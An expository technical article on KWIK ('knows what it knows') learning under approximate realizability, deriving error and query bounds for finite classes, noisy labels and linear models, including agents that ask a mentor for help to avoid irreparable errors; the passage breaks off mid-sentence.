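# KWIK and pessimistic-agent guarantees when the true environment is only close to the hypothesis class

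## Realizability, KWIK learning and agents that defer to a mentor

Learning theory is the branch of computer science and statistics that proves what a learning algorithm can and cannot achieve. A typical theorem limits a quantity such as the total number of wrong predictions the algorithm makes, or the number of times it has to ask a person for the answer. Many of these theorems assume realizability, which means that the truth the algorithm is trying to learn is one of the candidates it started with. In practice this assumption is usually false, though it may be nearly true. This matters most for algorithms whose main appeal is that they make few or no mistakes, because a proof that assumes the truth is among the candidates may guarantee very little when it isn't.

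### Hypotheses, mistakes and regret

The set of candidates is the hypothesis class, written H. Its members can be functions from inputs to outputs, environments (rules that give the probability of each observation after each action) or policies (rules for choosing actions). *Knows What It Knows* (Li, Littman and Walsh, 2008) gives the example of a bar with n regulars. One of them, the instigator, starts a fight whenever he is there, unless another regular, the peacemaker, is there too. The owner does not know who these two are and wants to predict from each evening's guest list whether there will be a fight. Each hypothesis names one instigator and one peacemaker, so the class has n(n − 1) members, or 380 for a bar with 20 regulars. In this example, realizability means that one of those pairs correctly predicts whether there is a fight on every evening.

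Theorists use the term "agnostic" for the case where the truth may lie outside the class (Balsubramani, 2015, *The Utility of Abstaining in Binary Classification*). An agnostic guarantee holds without realizability and compares the learner with the best member of the class instead of with the truth.

Few researchers defend realizability as a literal description. *No-Regret Linear Bandits under Gap-Adjusted Misspecification* (2025) calls it the elephant in the room of its field and adds, "Realizability is never true in practice!" *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk* (2017), a talk from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), gives a reason: an agent's hypotheses have to fit inside the agent, and the universe is too large to. Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, point out that a class containing every semicomputable world-model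 (roughly, every probabilistic world that a computer program can approximate) is large enough to make the assumption innocuous, but with that class they can no longer ensure that the agent's calculations are tractable. Any agent that someone can run will have a smaller class, so the assumption will no longer be innocuous.

Suppose now that the bar owner must make a prediction every evening and finds out afterwards what happened. A mistake bound limits the total number of wrong predictions, no matter how long the run lasts, even if an adversary picks the guest lists. The owner can achieve a good bound by majority vote, keeping every hypothesis that has fitted all the evenings so far and predicting whatever most of them predict. Each mistake eliminates at least half of the remaining hypotheses, and the true one is never eliminated, so the owner makes at most log₂|H| mistakes, where |H| is the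 number of hypotheses. With 380 hypotheses, that means at most 8 mistakes.

Regret is how much less reward a learner gets than some benchmark. If each wrong prediction reduces reward by one unit and the benchmark is the best hypothesis in the class, regret is the learner's number of mistakes minus that hypothesis's number of mistakes. Under realizability the best hypothesis makes no mistakes, so regret equals the learner's number of mistakes. Theorists usually count a learner as successful if its regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds T, because its average regret per round then goes to zero.

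### The KWIK protocol

A learner that satisfies a mistake bound can still be wrong without warning, even when an error would do the most harm. Li and colleagues proposed a stricter standard called KWIK ("knows what it knows"). Both the learner and the environment are given the class H, an accuracy ε and a tolerated probability of failure δ. The environment picks a target function h* from H, which is hidden from the learner. Each round then runs as follows.

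1. The environment chooses an input x, adversarially, and shows it to the learner.
2. The learner outputs either a prediction or a don't-know answer, written ⊥.
3. If the learner predicts, the prediction must lie within ε of the true value h*(x). One miss makes the entire run a failure. The learner sees no label.
4. If the learner answers ⊥, it observes the label: h*(x) itself, or a noisy version of it.

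The probability of a failed run must stay below δ, and the number of don't-know answers must stay below a fixed bound, ideally a polynomial in 1/ε, 1/δ and the parameters that describe H.

The motivation for KWIK came from reinforcement learning, where an agent's own choices decide which data it sees. Li and colleagues illustrate the danger with a traveller who repeatedly crosses a small network of roads. Each road has three known features, and its cost is a fixed but unknown weighted sum of them. The traveller tries the middle route first and finds that it costs 13. Ordinary regression can fit the observed road costs perfectly with the wrong weights, under which the top route would cost 14. The traveller then always takes the middle route and never finds out that the top route costs 12. A KWIK learner would detect that the costs seen so far do not determine the cost of the top route, because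 one of its roads has a feature vector that is not a linear combination of those already seen. It would therefore output ⊥, and a single trip along the top route would reveal the route's cost. With d features and no noise, the learner outputs ⊥ at most d times.

Enumeration is a very general algorithm for finite classes with noise-free labels. It keeps a list of the hypotheses that agree with every label observed so far. Given an input x, it computes the prediction of each hypothesis on the list. If the predictions all agree, it outputs that prediction. Otherwise, it outputs ⊥, observes the label and deletes every hypothesis that got it wrong.

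The target h* is in the class and never contradicts a label, so it is always among the survivors. When the survivors all agree on x, they agree with h*, so the prediction is correct. When they disagree, at least one of them is wrong about x, and the label removes it. The list starts with |H| hypotheses and always keeps h*, so the algorithm gives at most |H| − 1 don't-know answers. For the bar with 20 regulars, that is at most 379 don't-know answers, even though there are more than a million possible guest lists.

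Only the correctness half of this proof needs realizability. There are still at most |H| − 1 don't-know answers without it, because each ⊥ requires at least two surviving hypotheses and removes at least one. (The KWIK definition requires the bound on ⊥ to hold even when the target is outside H.) But without realizability, the surviving hypotheses can agree on a wrong prediction. Suppose the true rule matches one pair of regulars on every guest list except one. An adversary can show the owner other lists until only that pair is left, and then present the exceptional list every night. Each night the owner will make a confident error, meaning a wrong prediction or action without a don't-know answer or a query. Labels arrive only after ⊥, so the owner never discovers the error and can repeat it an unlimited number of times on that one input.

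### What the ban on mistakes costs

Even with realizability, KWIK can be far more demanding than a mistake bound. In *Trading off Mistakes and Don't-Know Predictions*, Sayedi, Zadimoghaddam and Blum use the class of 2ⁿ single-point indicator functions on n-bit strings, each of which labels one string positive and the rest negative. A mistake-bound learner predicts "negative" until it is wrong, and it makes only one mistake because that mistake reveals the positive string and therefore the target.

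An adversary can force a KWIK learner to answer ⊥ ("don't know") 2ⁿ − 1 times by presenting a new negative string each time. While at least two strings remain unseen, any of them could be the positive one, so the learner can justify neither "positive" nor "negative" for the next string. Once only one string remains, the learner can infer that it is positive. For n = 20, that means 1,048,575 don't-know answers instead of one mistake. This number equals |H| − 1, so the enumeration bound for finite classes can't be improved in general. Infinite classes can be even harder. Montasser (2026), in *Agnostic Online Learning with Reliable Abstention*, notes that when an adversary controls the whole sequence, learning with abstention is impossible even for intervals on a line.

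In the version that Sayedi and colleagues study, the learner sees the correct label every round, including the rounds on which it predicts. Under realizability and without noise, the labels on those rounds add nothing for a learner that never errs, since they only confirm its predictions. When the true function is outside the class, they matter a great deal because they reveal wrong predictions. For example, a bar owner who hears each morning what happened the night before will notice that predictions for the exceptional guest list keep turning out wrong.

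Noise also increases the number of don't-know answers a KWIK learner needs. Li and colleagues show that estimating a coin's bias to within ε, with failure probability δ, takes ln(2/δ)/(2ε²) of them, or about 1,060 when ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.01. For linear functions of d variables, the bound rises from d without noise to roughly d³/ε⁴ with it. KWIK works well mostly for small finite classes and low-dimensional linear ones, and MIRI lists this limitation as a drawback alongside the realizability assumption.

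### Mentors and irreparable errors

KWIK suits problems where some mistakes are irreparable. Most algorithms with regret guarantees learn by trying every kind of behaviour, which is tolerable if good results later can make up for bad ones now. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) considers cases where they can't, such as surgical robots, and calls any irreparable harm a catastrophe. An agent that can learn only by acting has no safe way to explore in these cases, because an untried action could be very good or disastrous and its observations don't show which. KWIK forbids confident errors but lets the learner ask questions instead, which is often feasible in high-stakes applications.

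For an agent that acts, the label comes from a mentor, a trusted person or policy that chooses the action when the agent asks. The agent's situation corresponds to the input x, a request for help (a query) to ⊥, and the mentor's action to the correct answer that the agent then observes. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025) measures regret against the mentor, which is the expected reward the mentor would have collected from the same starting point, minus what the agent collects. The paper also requires the number of queries to grow more slowly than T, so that the agent becomes self-sufficient. Both requirements are necessary because an agent could avoid errors by always asking, or avoid queries by never asking.

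In both papers by Plaut and colleagues, realizability means that the mentor's policy belongs to the class of policies the agent considers. The mentor need not be good, and an agent that matches a poor mentor has zero regret. Cohen and Hutter's pessimistic agent, which maximizes its worst-case expected reward over the environments it still finds plausible, needs two realizability assumptions, that one class contains the true environment and that another contains the mentor's policy.

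### Three ways to be near the class

Approximate realizability is the assumption that some member of the hypothesis class is close to the true environment. The resulting guarantees depend on how "close" is defined, and three definitions recur in the literature.

A hypothesis can be slightly wrong on every input. If f is the true function, the misspecification level is

D = min over h in H of max over x of |h(x) − f(x)|,

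the largest error, over all inputs, of the best hypothesis in the class. *Taming the Monster Every Context* (2026) adopts this kind of worst-case measure for problems in which a learner picks an option after seeing some context, and there a level of zero is simply realizability. For a small example, let H be the straight lines and let the truth be x² between 0 and 1. The best line is x − 1/8, and its error never exceeds 1/8, so D = 1/8. Yet the line is exactly right at only two points.

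Alternatively, a hypothesis can be badly wrong on a few inputs. With yes-or-no labels, every error is total, so D is useless because a single exception raises it from 0 to 1. It makes more sense to count the errors. *Optimal Prediction Using Expert Advice and Randomized Littlestone Dimension* (2023) treats this as the k-realizable setting, in which some hypothesis disagrees with at most k of the labels in the sequence. Each round counts separately, so an exceptional guest list that comes up on fifty evenings uses up fifty of the k allowed disagreements.

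For environments, the natural measure of closeness is based on probabilities. A model can be slightly wrong at every step, meaning that after any history and action, its probabilities for the next observation differ from the true ones by at most some small η. This difference is usually measured by variation distance, which is the most that two distributions can differ on the probability of any event. Small errors at each step add up. Suppose an environment has a 0.1% chance of breaking down at each step, and a model puts that chance at zero. The two differ by only 0.001 per step, but over a thousand steps the true chance of at least one breakdown is about 63%, while under the model it is still zero.

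### Graceful degradation

A guarantee degrades gracefully if the extra mistakes and extra queries it allows are proportional to the gap, whether the gap is D, k or η.

Mistake-bound learning offers a clean example, the weighted majority algorithm. Instead of deleting a hypothesis that errs, the learner halves its weight, and it predicts by weighted vote. Whenever the learner is wrong, at least half of the total weight was on the wrong side, so the total falls to at most three quarters of what it was. A hypothesis that errs k times keeps a weight of 2⁻ᵏ. After M mistakes, therefore, 2⁻ᵏ ≤ |H|(3/4)ᴹ, which rearranges to

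M ≤ 2.41 (k + log₂|H|).

Each label that does not fit the best hypothesis adds at most 2.41 mistakes. If the outcomes of ten evenings at the bar do not fit the best pair of regulars, the owner makes at most 44 mistakes in all. But the argument requires a label after every prediction, which the KWIK protocol does not provide.

An error guarantee proportional to the misspecification level D can still be weak if its multiplier, the approximation factor, is large. *No-Regret Linear Bandits under Gap-Adjusted Misspecification* reports that earlier work on linear models with d features obtained regret of order d√T + D√d·T over T rounds, up to logarithmic factors. The second term adds D√d per round, however long the agent runs. With 100 features and D = 0.01, that is a loss of about 0.1 per round, ten times the misspecification level.

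Other guarantees can fail catastrophically under even mild misspecification, according to *Agnostic Reinforcement Learning* (2025). In *Agnostic KWIK learning and efficient approximate reinforcement learning*, Szita and Szepesvári (2011) found that allowing for an imperfect hypothesis class can make KWIK learning substantially slower, even on simple problems.

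## KWIK learning when the best hypothesis is slightly wrong everywhere

Suppose the true function is 0 at every input, and the hypothesis class has two members. The first predicts 0.01 everywhere. The second predicts 0 at one particular input, x₁, and 1 at every other input. The first is the better hypothesis because it is never off by more than 0.01. But if x₁ comes first, the enumeration learner deletes it. The two predictions for x₁ differ, so the learner answers ⊥ and observes the label 0, which only the second hypothesis matches exactly. With one hypothesis left, the learner predicts 1 for every new input without answering ⊥, so it makes an error of 1 each time and never sees another label.

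The exceptional guest list at the bar also led to endless confident errors, but only on a single input. Here the learner is wrong on every input except one, even though the class contains an almost perfect hypothesis. Reducing the misspecification level D doesn't help. If the first hypothesis predicted 0.000001 instead of 0.01, the learner would still delete it and make errors of size 1.

The obvious remedy is to tolerate small contradictions between a hypothesis and the data. This works, at least for finite classes, but it limits the learner's accuracy and, for some classes, greatly increases the number of don't-know answers.

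### A standard that allows for a gap

The agnostic KWIK model of Szita and Szepesvári drops realizability and allows nonzero approximation errors. A natural way to write this down is to keep the KWIK protocol and change only what counts as an accurate prediction. The environment may now pick any true function f, inside H or outside it, as long as some hypothesis h* in H is within D of f at every input. With probability at least 1 − δ, every prediction p that the learner makes for an input x must then satisfy

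|p − f(x)| ≤ rD + ε,

and the number of don't-know answers must stay below a bound that does not depend on how long the run lasts. The number r is the approximation factor. When D = 0, this is ordinary KWIK learning.

A learner can usually reduce ε by asking more questions, but no amount of data removes the rD term, because D depends only on the hypothesis class and the truth. The algorithm determines r, and a good algorithm keeps it small.

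One could also compare predictions with the best hypothesis instead of with the truth. *reliable prediction*, an Alignment Forum post about predicting how a person would answer questions, does this by requiring each prediction to lie within ε of the prediction of some hypothesis that is good relative to the learner. If that hypothesis is h*, the prediction is within D + ε of the truth, which would mean an approximation factor of 1. No learner can achieve a factor of 1 in general when D is above zero.

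Some guarantees avoid the issue by assuming that the gap is small compared with the desired accuracy. *Interactive Machine Learning* (2025) measures misspecification in the same way, for functions that estimate a conditional probability, and bounds the learner's excess error only when the misspecification is no larger than the desired accuracy. It contrasts this result with an algorithm by Puchkin and Zhivotovskiy that needs no assumption about the approximation error but is computationally inefficient.

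### Repairing enumeration

For a finite class with noise-free labels, a small change to Li and colleagues' enumeration algorithm is enough. The bounds from here on adapt their argument and are not theorems of Szita and Szepesvári. The learner needs to know D or an upper bound on it. It starts with all of H on its list and treats each input x as follows.

1. It finds the lowest and the highest prediction for x among the hypotheses on the list.
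2. If these differ by at most 2D, it predicts the midpoint between them.
3. Otherwise it answers ⊥, observes the label, and deletes every hypothesis whose prediction was off by more than D.

The best hypothesis h* is never off by more than D, so it always stays on the list. When the learner predicts, h*(x) lies in an interval of length at most 2D, so the midpoint is within D of h*(x). The truth is also within D of h*(x), so the error is at most 2D. The approximation factor is therefore 2, with ε = 0.

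On each don't-know round, the lowest and highest predictions differ by more than 2D, so the label can't be within D of both. The learner therefore eliminates at least one of the two hypotheses each time, which limits it to |H| − 1 don't-know answers, the same as under realizability.

In the opening example, D = 0.01. The predictions for x₁ are 0.01 and 0, which are close enough that the learner predicts 0.005 without asking. On the next input the predictions are 0.01 and 1, so the learner answers ⊥, observes 0 and deletes the second hypothesis. After that it always predicts 0.01. It asks only one question, and its largest error is 0.01.

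The learner should output the midpoint because an arbitrary survivor's prediction could be 2D away from h* and so 3D away from the truth. The threshold of 2D is also the smallest that works. With a smaller threshold, the learner would sometimes answer ⊥ when the two extreme predictions were exactly 2D apart, and a label halfway between them would eliminate neither hypothesis. It could then answer ⊥ repeatedly without shortening its list.

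This also means that the original KWIK standard can still be met without realizability. If someone needs predictions accurate to within 0.05 and knows that the best hypothesis is never off by more than 0.025, the repaired algorithm provides them without increasing the worst-case number of questions for a class of that size. They can't, however, get predictions accurate to within 0.03.

### No KWIK learner can guarantee less than twice the gap

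Let the class contain two constant hypotheses, 0.4 and 0.6, and let D = 0.1. The true function can take any values between 0.3 and 0.5 if 0.4 is the good hypothesis, or between 0.5 and 0.7 if 0.6 is. An adversary presents a new input every round, and whenever the learner answers ⊥, the label is 0.5. This is exactly 0.1 away from both hypotheses, so it rules out neither.

No matter how many labels of 0.5 the learner has observed, the true value at the next input could still be 0.3 or 0.7. A prediction of 0.5 would be off by 0.2 in either case, and any other prediction would be off by more than 0.2 in one of them. A learner that guarantees an error below 0.2, which is 2D, must therefore answer ⊥ ("don't know"). The label it then receives is again 0.5, which leaves both values possible at the next input, so the learner keeps answering ⊥ for as long as new inputs arrive.

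Randomizing doesn't help the learner. Suppose it answers ⊥ at most B times and the adversary prepares N inputs, with N much larger than B. The adversary picks one input at random, sets the truth there to 0.3 or 0.7 by a coin toss, and sets it to 0.5 everywhere else. When the special input arrives, the learner has seen nothing unusual, so it predicts with probability at least 1 − B/N. No prediction is less than 0.2 away from both values, so the learner fails with probability close to one half.

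The construction works for any D, with two constants placed 2D apart. The repaired algorithm handles the same two hypotheses by predicting 0.5 every time, so it never answers "don't know". Lowering the guaranteed error even slightly below 2D therefore raises the number of don't-know answers from zero to unlimited.

A KWIK learner has to accept an error of 2D, even when its class contains a hypothesis with an error of only D, because it gets no feedback on its predictions. Suppose it saw the label after every prediction and always deleted the hypotheses that were off by more than D. If the midpoint prediction was off by more than D, for example because the truth was higher, the hypothesis with the lowest prediction would be off by even more, and the learner would delete it. Every error larger than D would therefore remove at least one hypothesis, and the don't-know answers and errors above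 D would together number at most |H| − 1. With the constants 0.4 and 0.6, the first label of 0.3 or 0.7 would rule out one constant, and the learner would use the other from then on. A KWIK learner sees no label after making the same error, so it can repeat the error on every later input.

### Why the labels are missing

*Large-Scale Bandit Problems and KWIK Learning* (Abernethy, Amin and colleagues, 2013) gives a reason why the KWIK protocol withholds labels even though they are so useful. The paper considers an agent that faces a new situation each round, such as a web user with a known profile, and has to choose from a large set of actions, such as advertisements to display. The agent observes only the payoff of the action it takes.

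Their algorithm puts a KWIK learner inside the agent. Before acting, the agent queries the learner for the payoffs of candidate actions, one at a time. If the learner returns ⊥ for a candidate, the agent takes that action and uses the payoff it receives as the label. If the learner never returns ⊥, the agent takes the best action its search finds. Most of the learner's predictions are therefore about actions the agent does not take, and these predictions get no labels.

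Under realizability, and with payoffs between 0 and 1, Abernethy and colleagues bound the average regret per round by B/T + ε + δ, where B is the learner's limit on don't-know answers. They also show that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, the agent can't in general replace the KWIK learner with a more ordinary one that sees every label and achieves low regret on any sequence of inputs. They construct a class that has an efficient learner of that kind but no efficient algorithm for choosing actions. An agent therefore has a good reason to use KWIK predictions, even though misspecification damages them the most.

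With the repaired enumeration algorithm inside such an agent, the damage stays moderate. Take a finite set of actions, noise-free payoffs and a class whose best hypothesis is within D of the true payoff for every combination of situation and action. On a round without a ⊥, every predicted payoff is within 2D of the truth. The agent picks the action with the highest prediction. At worst the learner has overestimated that action by 2D and underestimated the best one by 2D, so the agent loses at most 4D. On a round with a ⊥ it may lose everything, which is at most 1, but that happens no more than |H| − 1 times. Over T rounds,

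regret ≤ |H| − 1 + 4DT.

With 100 hypotheses, D = 0.01 and 10,000 rounds, that comes to 499, or about 0.05 per round. As the run gets longer, the first part becomes negligible per round, while the second stays at 0.04. Halving the gap halves this permanent loss, which is the kind of graceful degradation that matters most here.

### A tiny gap can still cost a million questions

So far, D has affected only the accuracy. The limit of |H| − 1 don't-know answers is the same with and without realizability, but it is a limit for the worst class of a given size. Many classes need far fewer don't-know answers under realizability, and they can lose that advantage as soon as D is above zero. This is how the slowdown that Szita and Szepesvári found can occur even though the limit doesn't change.

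A variation on the single-point functions shows how abruptly this can happen. The class has N = 2²⁰ (1,048,576) hypotheses, one for each string of 20 bits, numbered from 1 to N. Hypothesis i predicts 1 + D·i/N at its own string and D·i/N at every other string. The offset D·i/N is at most D and is different for each hypothesis.

If the true function is in this class and the labels have no noise, the learner needs only one don't-know answer. It answers ⊥ on the first input, then works out the offset from the label, which identifies the true hypothesis.

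If the true function is a single-point function with no offset, it is still within D of the corresponding hypothesis at every input, but its labels no longer contain the information that made learning easy. The adversary can therefore present new strings with label 0 one after another, as with the plain single-point functions, and any learner that guarantees an error below one half must output ⊥ on all 1,048,575 of them.

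D can be arbitrarily small in this argument. Even when D is one billionth, the number of don't-know answers jumps from 1 to 1,048,575. No bound proportional to D, or even continuous in D, can describe this number for this class. Accuracy still degrades gently, since the repaired algorithm's error never exceeds 2D.

The example is contrived, since nobody would deliberately record a hypothesis's identity in its ninth decimal place, but a learner that treats its labels as exact will use any difference between them, however small. For instance, two exact labels at nearly identical inputs determine a straight line everywhere, but a slight error in either label can make that line very wrong elsewhere. If a KWIK algorithm needs very few questions in the realizable case, it is worth checking whether it does so by inferring a lot from tiny differences. If it does, its low number of don't-know answers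 probably depends on realizability.

### Noisy labels

When labels are random, a single label is no longer enough to refute a hypothesis. In *reliable prediction* there are 100 experts, each of which predicts the probability that a person will answer yes to a question. The learner outputs a prediction when the experts that have done well so far agree to within ε, and otherwise asks the person, who answers yes or no. A yes doesn't refute an expert that gave a probability of 0.4, so the learner has to judge the expert on its record over many questions.

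A gap between the class and the truth makes those records harder to interpret. Unlike random noise, misspecification doesn't average out over many labels, because an adversary can choose inputs on which h* always errs in the same direction. If the learner compared h* with another hypothesis on inputs where the two nearly agree, the other hypothesis could have the smaller error every time. The learner should therefore compare two hypotheses only on inputs where their predictions differ by much more than the gap.

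Let f(x) be the true average label, with all labels between 0 and 1. In one such test, the learner answers ⊥ when the lowest and highest surviving predictions differ by more than 2D + 2ε. For that pair of hypotheses, it then records how far the label falls from the midpoint between their predictions, and on which side. After n records for the same pair, it adds up the distances on each side and deletes the hypothesis whose side has the smaller total.

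If h* belongs to the pair, its prediction is more than D + ε from the midpoint. The true average is within D of that prediction, so it lies on h*'s side of the midpoint by more than ε, every time. By Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average of bounded random quantities is likely to stray from its expected value, the chance that n records nevertheless favour the rival is at most e^(−2nε²). Taking

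n = ln(|H|/δ)/(2ε²)

keeps the total chance of ever deleting h* below δ. When the learner does predict, the midpoint is within D + ε of h*(x) and so within 2D + ε of the truth. The approximation factor is still 2.

Each of the |H|(|H| − 1)/2 pairs may need n questions. With 100 experts, ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.01, n is about 1,840, so the total could reach 9.1 million, compared with 99 when labels are free of noise.

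A learner can ask far fewer questions if it accepts a larger error. Suppose it answers ⊥ only when the surviving hypotheses' predictions spread over more than 4D + 4ε, and uses each label to compare every pair of survivors that differ by more than 2D + 2ε. Whenever it answers ⊥, at least one of the two extreme predictions is more than 2D + 2ε from h*(x), so the label adds to the evidence against some rival of h*. Each rival can survive only n such comparisons. The total falls to n(|H| − 1), about 182,000 questions, but the error can now be as large as 3D + 2ε. If D = 0.01, the guaranteed error is 0.13 instead of 0.07. Halving ε lowers the guaranteed error to 0.08 but requires four times as many questions, roughly 730,000.

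A better test might need fewer questions than either of these rules. D appears in neither total, so at a fixed ε the large number of questions is due to noise. Misspecification matters when choosing between the two rules, because the one with the smaller multiple of D needs more questions.

### Classes that are not finite

All of these limits grow with the number of hypotheses, so they don't directly apply to a class with continuous parameters. Such a class can be replaced by a finite grid, and Abernethy and colleagues mention covering techniques of this kind for obtaining KWIK learners for smoothly varying functions. If every member of the class is within γ of some grid point at all inputs, then the best grid point is within D + γ of the truth. The repaired algorithm's error is then at most twice that, 2D + 2γ, with γ playing the role of ε.

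But a grid with ten parameters and ten values for each has ten billion points, and the algorithm may have to answer ⊥ almost that many times. Learning an exact linear model with ten weights would take at most ten ⊥ answers.

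## How linear models multiply a small approximation error

Linear models need so few don't-know answers because they extrapolate. Each label narrows down the weights, and the weights determine the prediction at every input, even far from the data. But extrapolation also carries errors from one input to another and can enlarge them. The repaired enumeration algorithm for finite classes has an error of at most 2D, where D is the misspecification level. For linear models with d features, the guaranteed error bound is about √d times D even when the learner chooses its data well, and the error can be far larger when it chooses poorly.

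### How a learner decides that its data cover an input

The first KWIK algorithm for noisy linear regression comes from Strehl and Littman, in *Online Linear Regression and Its Application to Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*. Given a new input x, the algorithm writes it as a weighted sum of inputs whose labels it has already seen,

x = c₁x₁ + c₂x₂ + … + cₘxₘ.

If the true function is linear and x is a weighted sum of past inputs, the same weighted sum of their labels estimates the label of x. Many choices of weights may work, and the algorithm uses the one with the smallest sum of squares. When that sum of squares is small, the estimate puts a small weight on each of many labels, so their noise mostly cancels. The algorithm answers ⊥ if the sum of squares is large, or if x has a large component in directions in which the past inputs hardly vary.

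Walsh, Szita and colleagues (2009), in *Exploring compact reinforcement-learning representations with linear regression*, replace the two tests with one. Their learner maintains a matrix

Q = (I + x₁x₁ᵀ + … + xₘxₘᵀ)⁻¹,

where I is the identity matrix and x₁ to xₘ are the inputs on which it has answered ⊥. Multiplying by Q shrinks a vector a lot if it points in a direction with plenty of data, and hardly at all if it points in a new direction. The learner predicts when the length of Qx is below a threshold α. Otherwise it answers ⊥, observes the label and adds x to the matrix.

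The trace of Q, the sum of its diagonal entries, limits the number of don't-know answers. It starts at d and stays positive, and each don't-know answer (⊥) lowers it by at least α²/2, so the learner gives fewer than 2d/α² of them. With noisy labels, an accuracy of ε requires α to be of order ε², so the limit is of order d/ε⁴ up to logarithmic factors, compared with d³/ε⁴ for Strehl and Littman's algorithm.

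The learner uses only the inputs to decide whether to ask for a label, so the limit on don't-know answers holds even if the true function isn't linear, and labels that fit no linear function never lead it to ask more questions. With this algorithm, misspecification harms only the accuracy of the predictions.

### Errors grow with the sum of the weights

The size of the damage takes only a few lines to derive. Suppose the true function is f(x) = θ·x + Δ(x), where θ holds the weights of the best linear function and |Δ(x)| never exceeds D. Leave out noise, and let the learner predict p = c₁f(x₁) + … + cₘf(xₘ). The linear parts of p and f(x) cancel, because x is the same weighted sum of the past inputs. What remains is

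p − f(x) = c₁Δ(x₁) + … + cₘΔ(xₘ) − Δ(x),

and therefore

|p − f(x)| ≤ D(1 + |c₁| + … + |cₘ|).

If the inputs are all different, an adversary can attain this bound by choosing the sign of each error to match its weight.

The simplest bad case has one feature and one past input, at 0.01. To predict at 1, the learner multiplies the old label by 100. Suppose D = 0.01 and the true function is 0.01 at the old input and 0 at the new one. The zero function is within D of the truth at both inputs, but the learner infers a slope of 1 and predicts 1, so its error is 1. If the true value at the new input were −0.01, the error would be 1.01, which is the formula's upper bound. The noise-free learner of Li and colleagues would predict 1 here instead of answering ⊥, because the new input is a multiple of the old one and so counts as covered.

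As with finite classes, averaging reduces noise but may not reduce the error from misspecification. If a learner averages 100 labels, each with a weight of 0.01, independent noise shrinks to a tenth, but misspecification can still contribute a full D. The KWIK tests directly control the sum of the squared weights, which the noise depends on, but the error from misspecification depends on the sum of the weights' absolute values.

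The test that Walsh and colleagues use prevents the worst extrapolation. With α = 0.1, their learner would predict 0 at the input 0.01 without asking for a label. At the input 1, it would answer ⊥ ten times before making a prediction, which would give each of the ten labels a weight of 1/11, so the absolute weights would add up to less than 1 instead of 100.

With many features the protection is weaker. Walsh and colleagues assume exact linearity, but one can add a gap of D to their proof. The proof shows that the squared weights sum to at most α whenever the learner predicts, and there are fewer than 2d/α² labels to spread them over. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the absolute weights then sum to less than √(2d/α), so the error is at most

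ε + D(1 + √(2d/α)).

Making ε smaller requires a lower α, which raises the multiplier of D. With 100 features, the multiplier is about 46 at α = 0.1 and about 448 at α = 0.001. Setting the learner up for very high accuracy may therefore give a worse guarantee than settling for moderate accuracy.

A different test largely removes this conflict. Zhang, He and colleagues (2023), in *On the Interplay Between Misspecification and Sub-optimality Gap in Linear Contextual Bandits*, study bandits, in which an agent repeatedly picks an action, described by d features, and sees only that action's reward. Their agent sees a reward every round, but it deliberately learns only from rounds in which √(xᵀQx) is at least a threshold Γ. It therefore learns from the same kind of data as a KWIK learner. With inputs and weight vectors of length at most 1, it stores at most 16d·ln(3/Γ)/Γ² data points, and misspecification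 adds at most DΓ times the square root of that number to its error in estimating the linear part. The Γ outside the logarithm cancels, which leaves

4D√(d·ln(3/Γ)).

If the agent stored every round, the number of data points would grow without limit, and so would this part of the guarantee. Discarding data keeps it bounded, but the constants can still make it large. With 100 features, D = 0.01 and Γ = 0.01, the expression comes to about 0.95, which is useless for rewards between 0 and 1.

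### Choosing where to ask

In the KWIK protocol, an adversary picks the inputs. An agent with a known list of actions can often pick them itself and do much better. In the one-feature example, it should ask about the input 1 rather than 0.01, because every other input up to 1 then needs a weight of at most 1.

*Learning with Good Feature Representations in Bandits and in RL* (Lattimore, Szepesvári and Weisz, 2019) extends this to d features using the theory of optimal experimental design. The learner assigns a weight ρ(a) to each action a, with the weights adding up to 1, and forms the matrix G, the sum of ρ(a)aaᵀ over all actions. Kiefer and Wolfowitz proved in 1960 that some choice of weights makes bᵀG⁻¹b at most d for every action b. If a bound of 2d is enough, the learner needs to query only 4d·ln(ln d) + 16 actions, no matter how many there are.

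The bound on the error then comes from the sum of the weights again. When weighted least squares predicts the reward of b, it gives the label of a the weight ρ(a)·bᵀG⁻¹a. The sum of the absolute weights is thus the average of |bᵀG⁻¹a| under the shares ρ. An average of absolute values never exceeds the root mean square, which here equals √(bᵀG⁻¹b) and so is at most √(2d). Without noise, every prediction is within

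D(1 + √(2d))

of the truth. With 100 features and D = 0.01, the learner makes about 627 queries and is never off by more than 0.15, even if there are a billion actions. If it then picks the action with the highest predicted reward, it loses at most 0.30 compared with the best one.

Ordinary regression avoids the factor of √d. Lattimore and colleagues note that when training and test inputs come from the same distribution, the mean squared error after n labels is of order d/n + D², so misspecification contributes about D to a typical error. The √d factor arises when predictions must be accurate at every input. An agent that picks the action with the highest prediction can't easily do without that accuracy, because it tends to pick the action the model overestimates most.

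### What a smaller multiplier costs

Du, Kakade and colleagues (2019), in *Is a Good Representation Sufficient for Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, found what prevents the multiplier from being much smaller. At most d vectors in d dimensions can be exactly perpendicular to each other, but exponentially many can be nearly perpendicular. Suppose each action has its own vector of length 1 from such a collection, and one secret action gives a reward s while all the others give 0. The linear function whose weights are s times the secret action's vector predicts s for that action and almost 0 for the rest. The rewards are therefore linear up to a small error D, yet every zero the agent observes rules out only one candidate. These rewards are the single-point functions again, and they lie close to a class with only d parameters.

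Du and colleagues place the secret at one leaf of a binary tree, where the agent makes H choices in a row. If the tree is large enough, finding a policy within 1/2 of the best can take on the order of e^(dD²/16) attempts, even when the agent knows where every choice leads. For d = 100 features and D = 0.01, the exponent is only 0.0006, so the bound is uninformative. It becomes large only when D is large compared with √(1/d).

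Lattimore and colleagues adapted the argument to a single choice among many actions, with a result that says more about this example. For some sets of features, finding an action within s of the best takes at least

½·exp((d − 1)D²/(8s²))

queries on average, for any s above D. With 100 features and D = 0.01, getting only just within reach of 0.01 takes about 118,000 queries. At s = 0.02 the bound has already dropped to 11. Optimal design guarantees 0.30 for 627 queries, so for a problem of this size the two results leave a wide range undecided. The dependence on √d shows up with more features. With 10,000 of them, even coming within 0.1, or ten times D, takes more than 130,000 queries.

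The same vectors yield a limit for KWIK learning. Let an adversary present them one at a time, always with the label 0. Each new vector could still be the secret one, with a true value of s, so a learner that guarantees an error below s/2 has to answer ⊥ every time. Setting s = 2rD, a guaranteed error below rD requires at least about

exp((d − 1)/(32r²))
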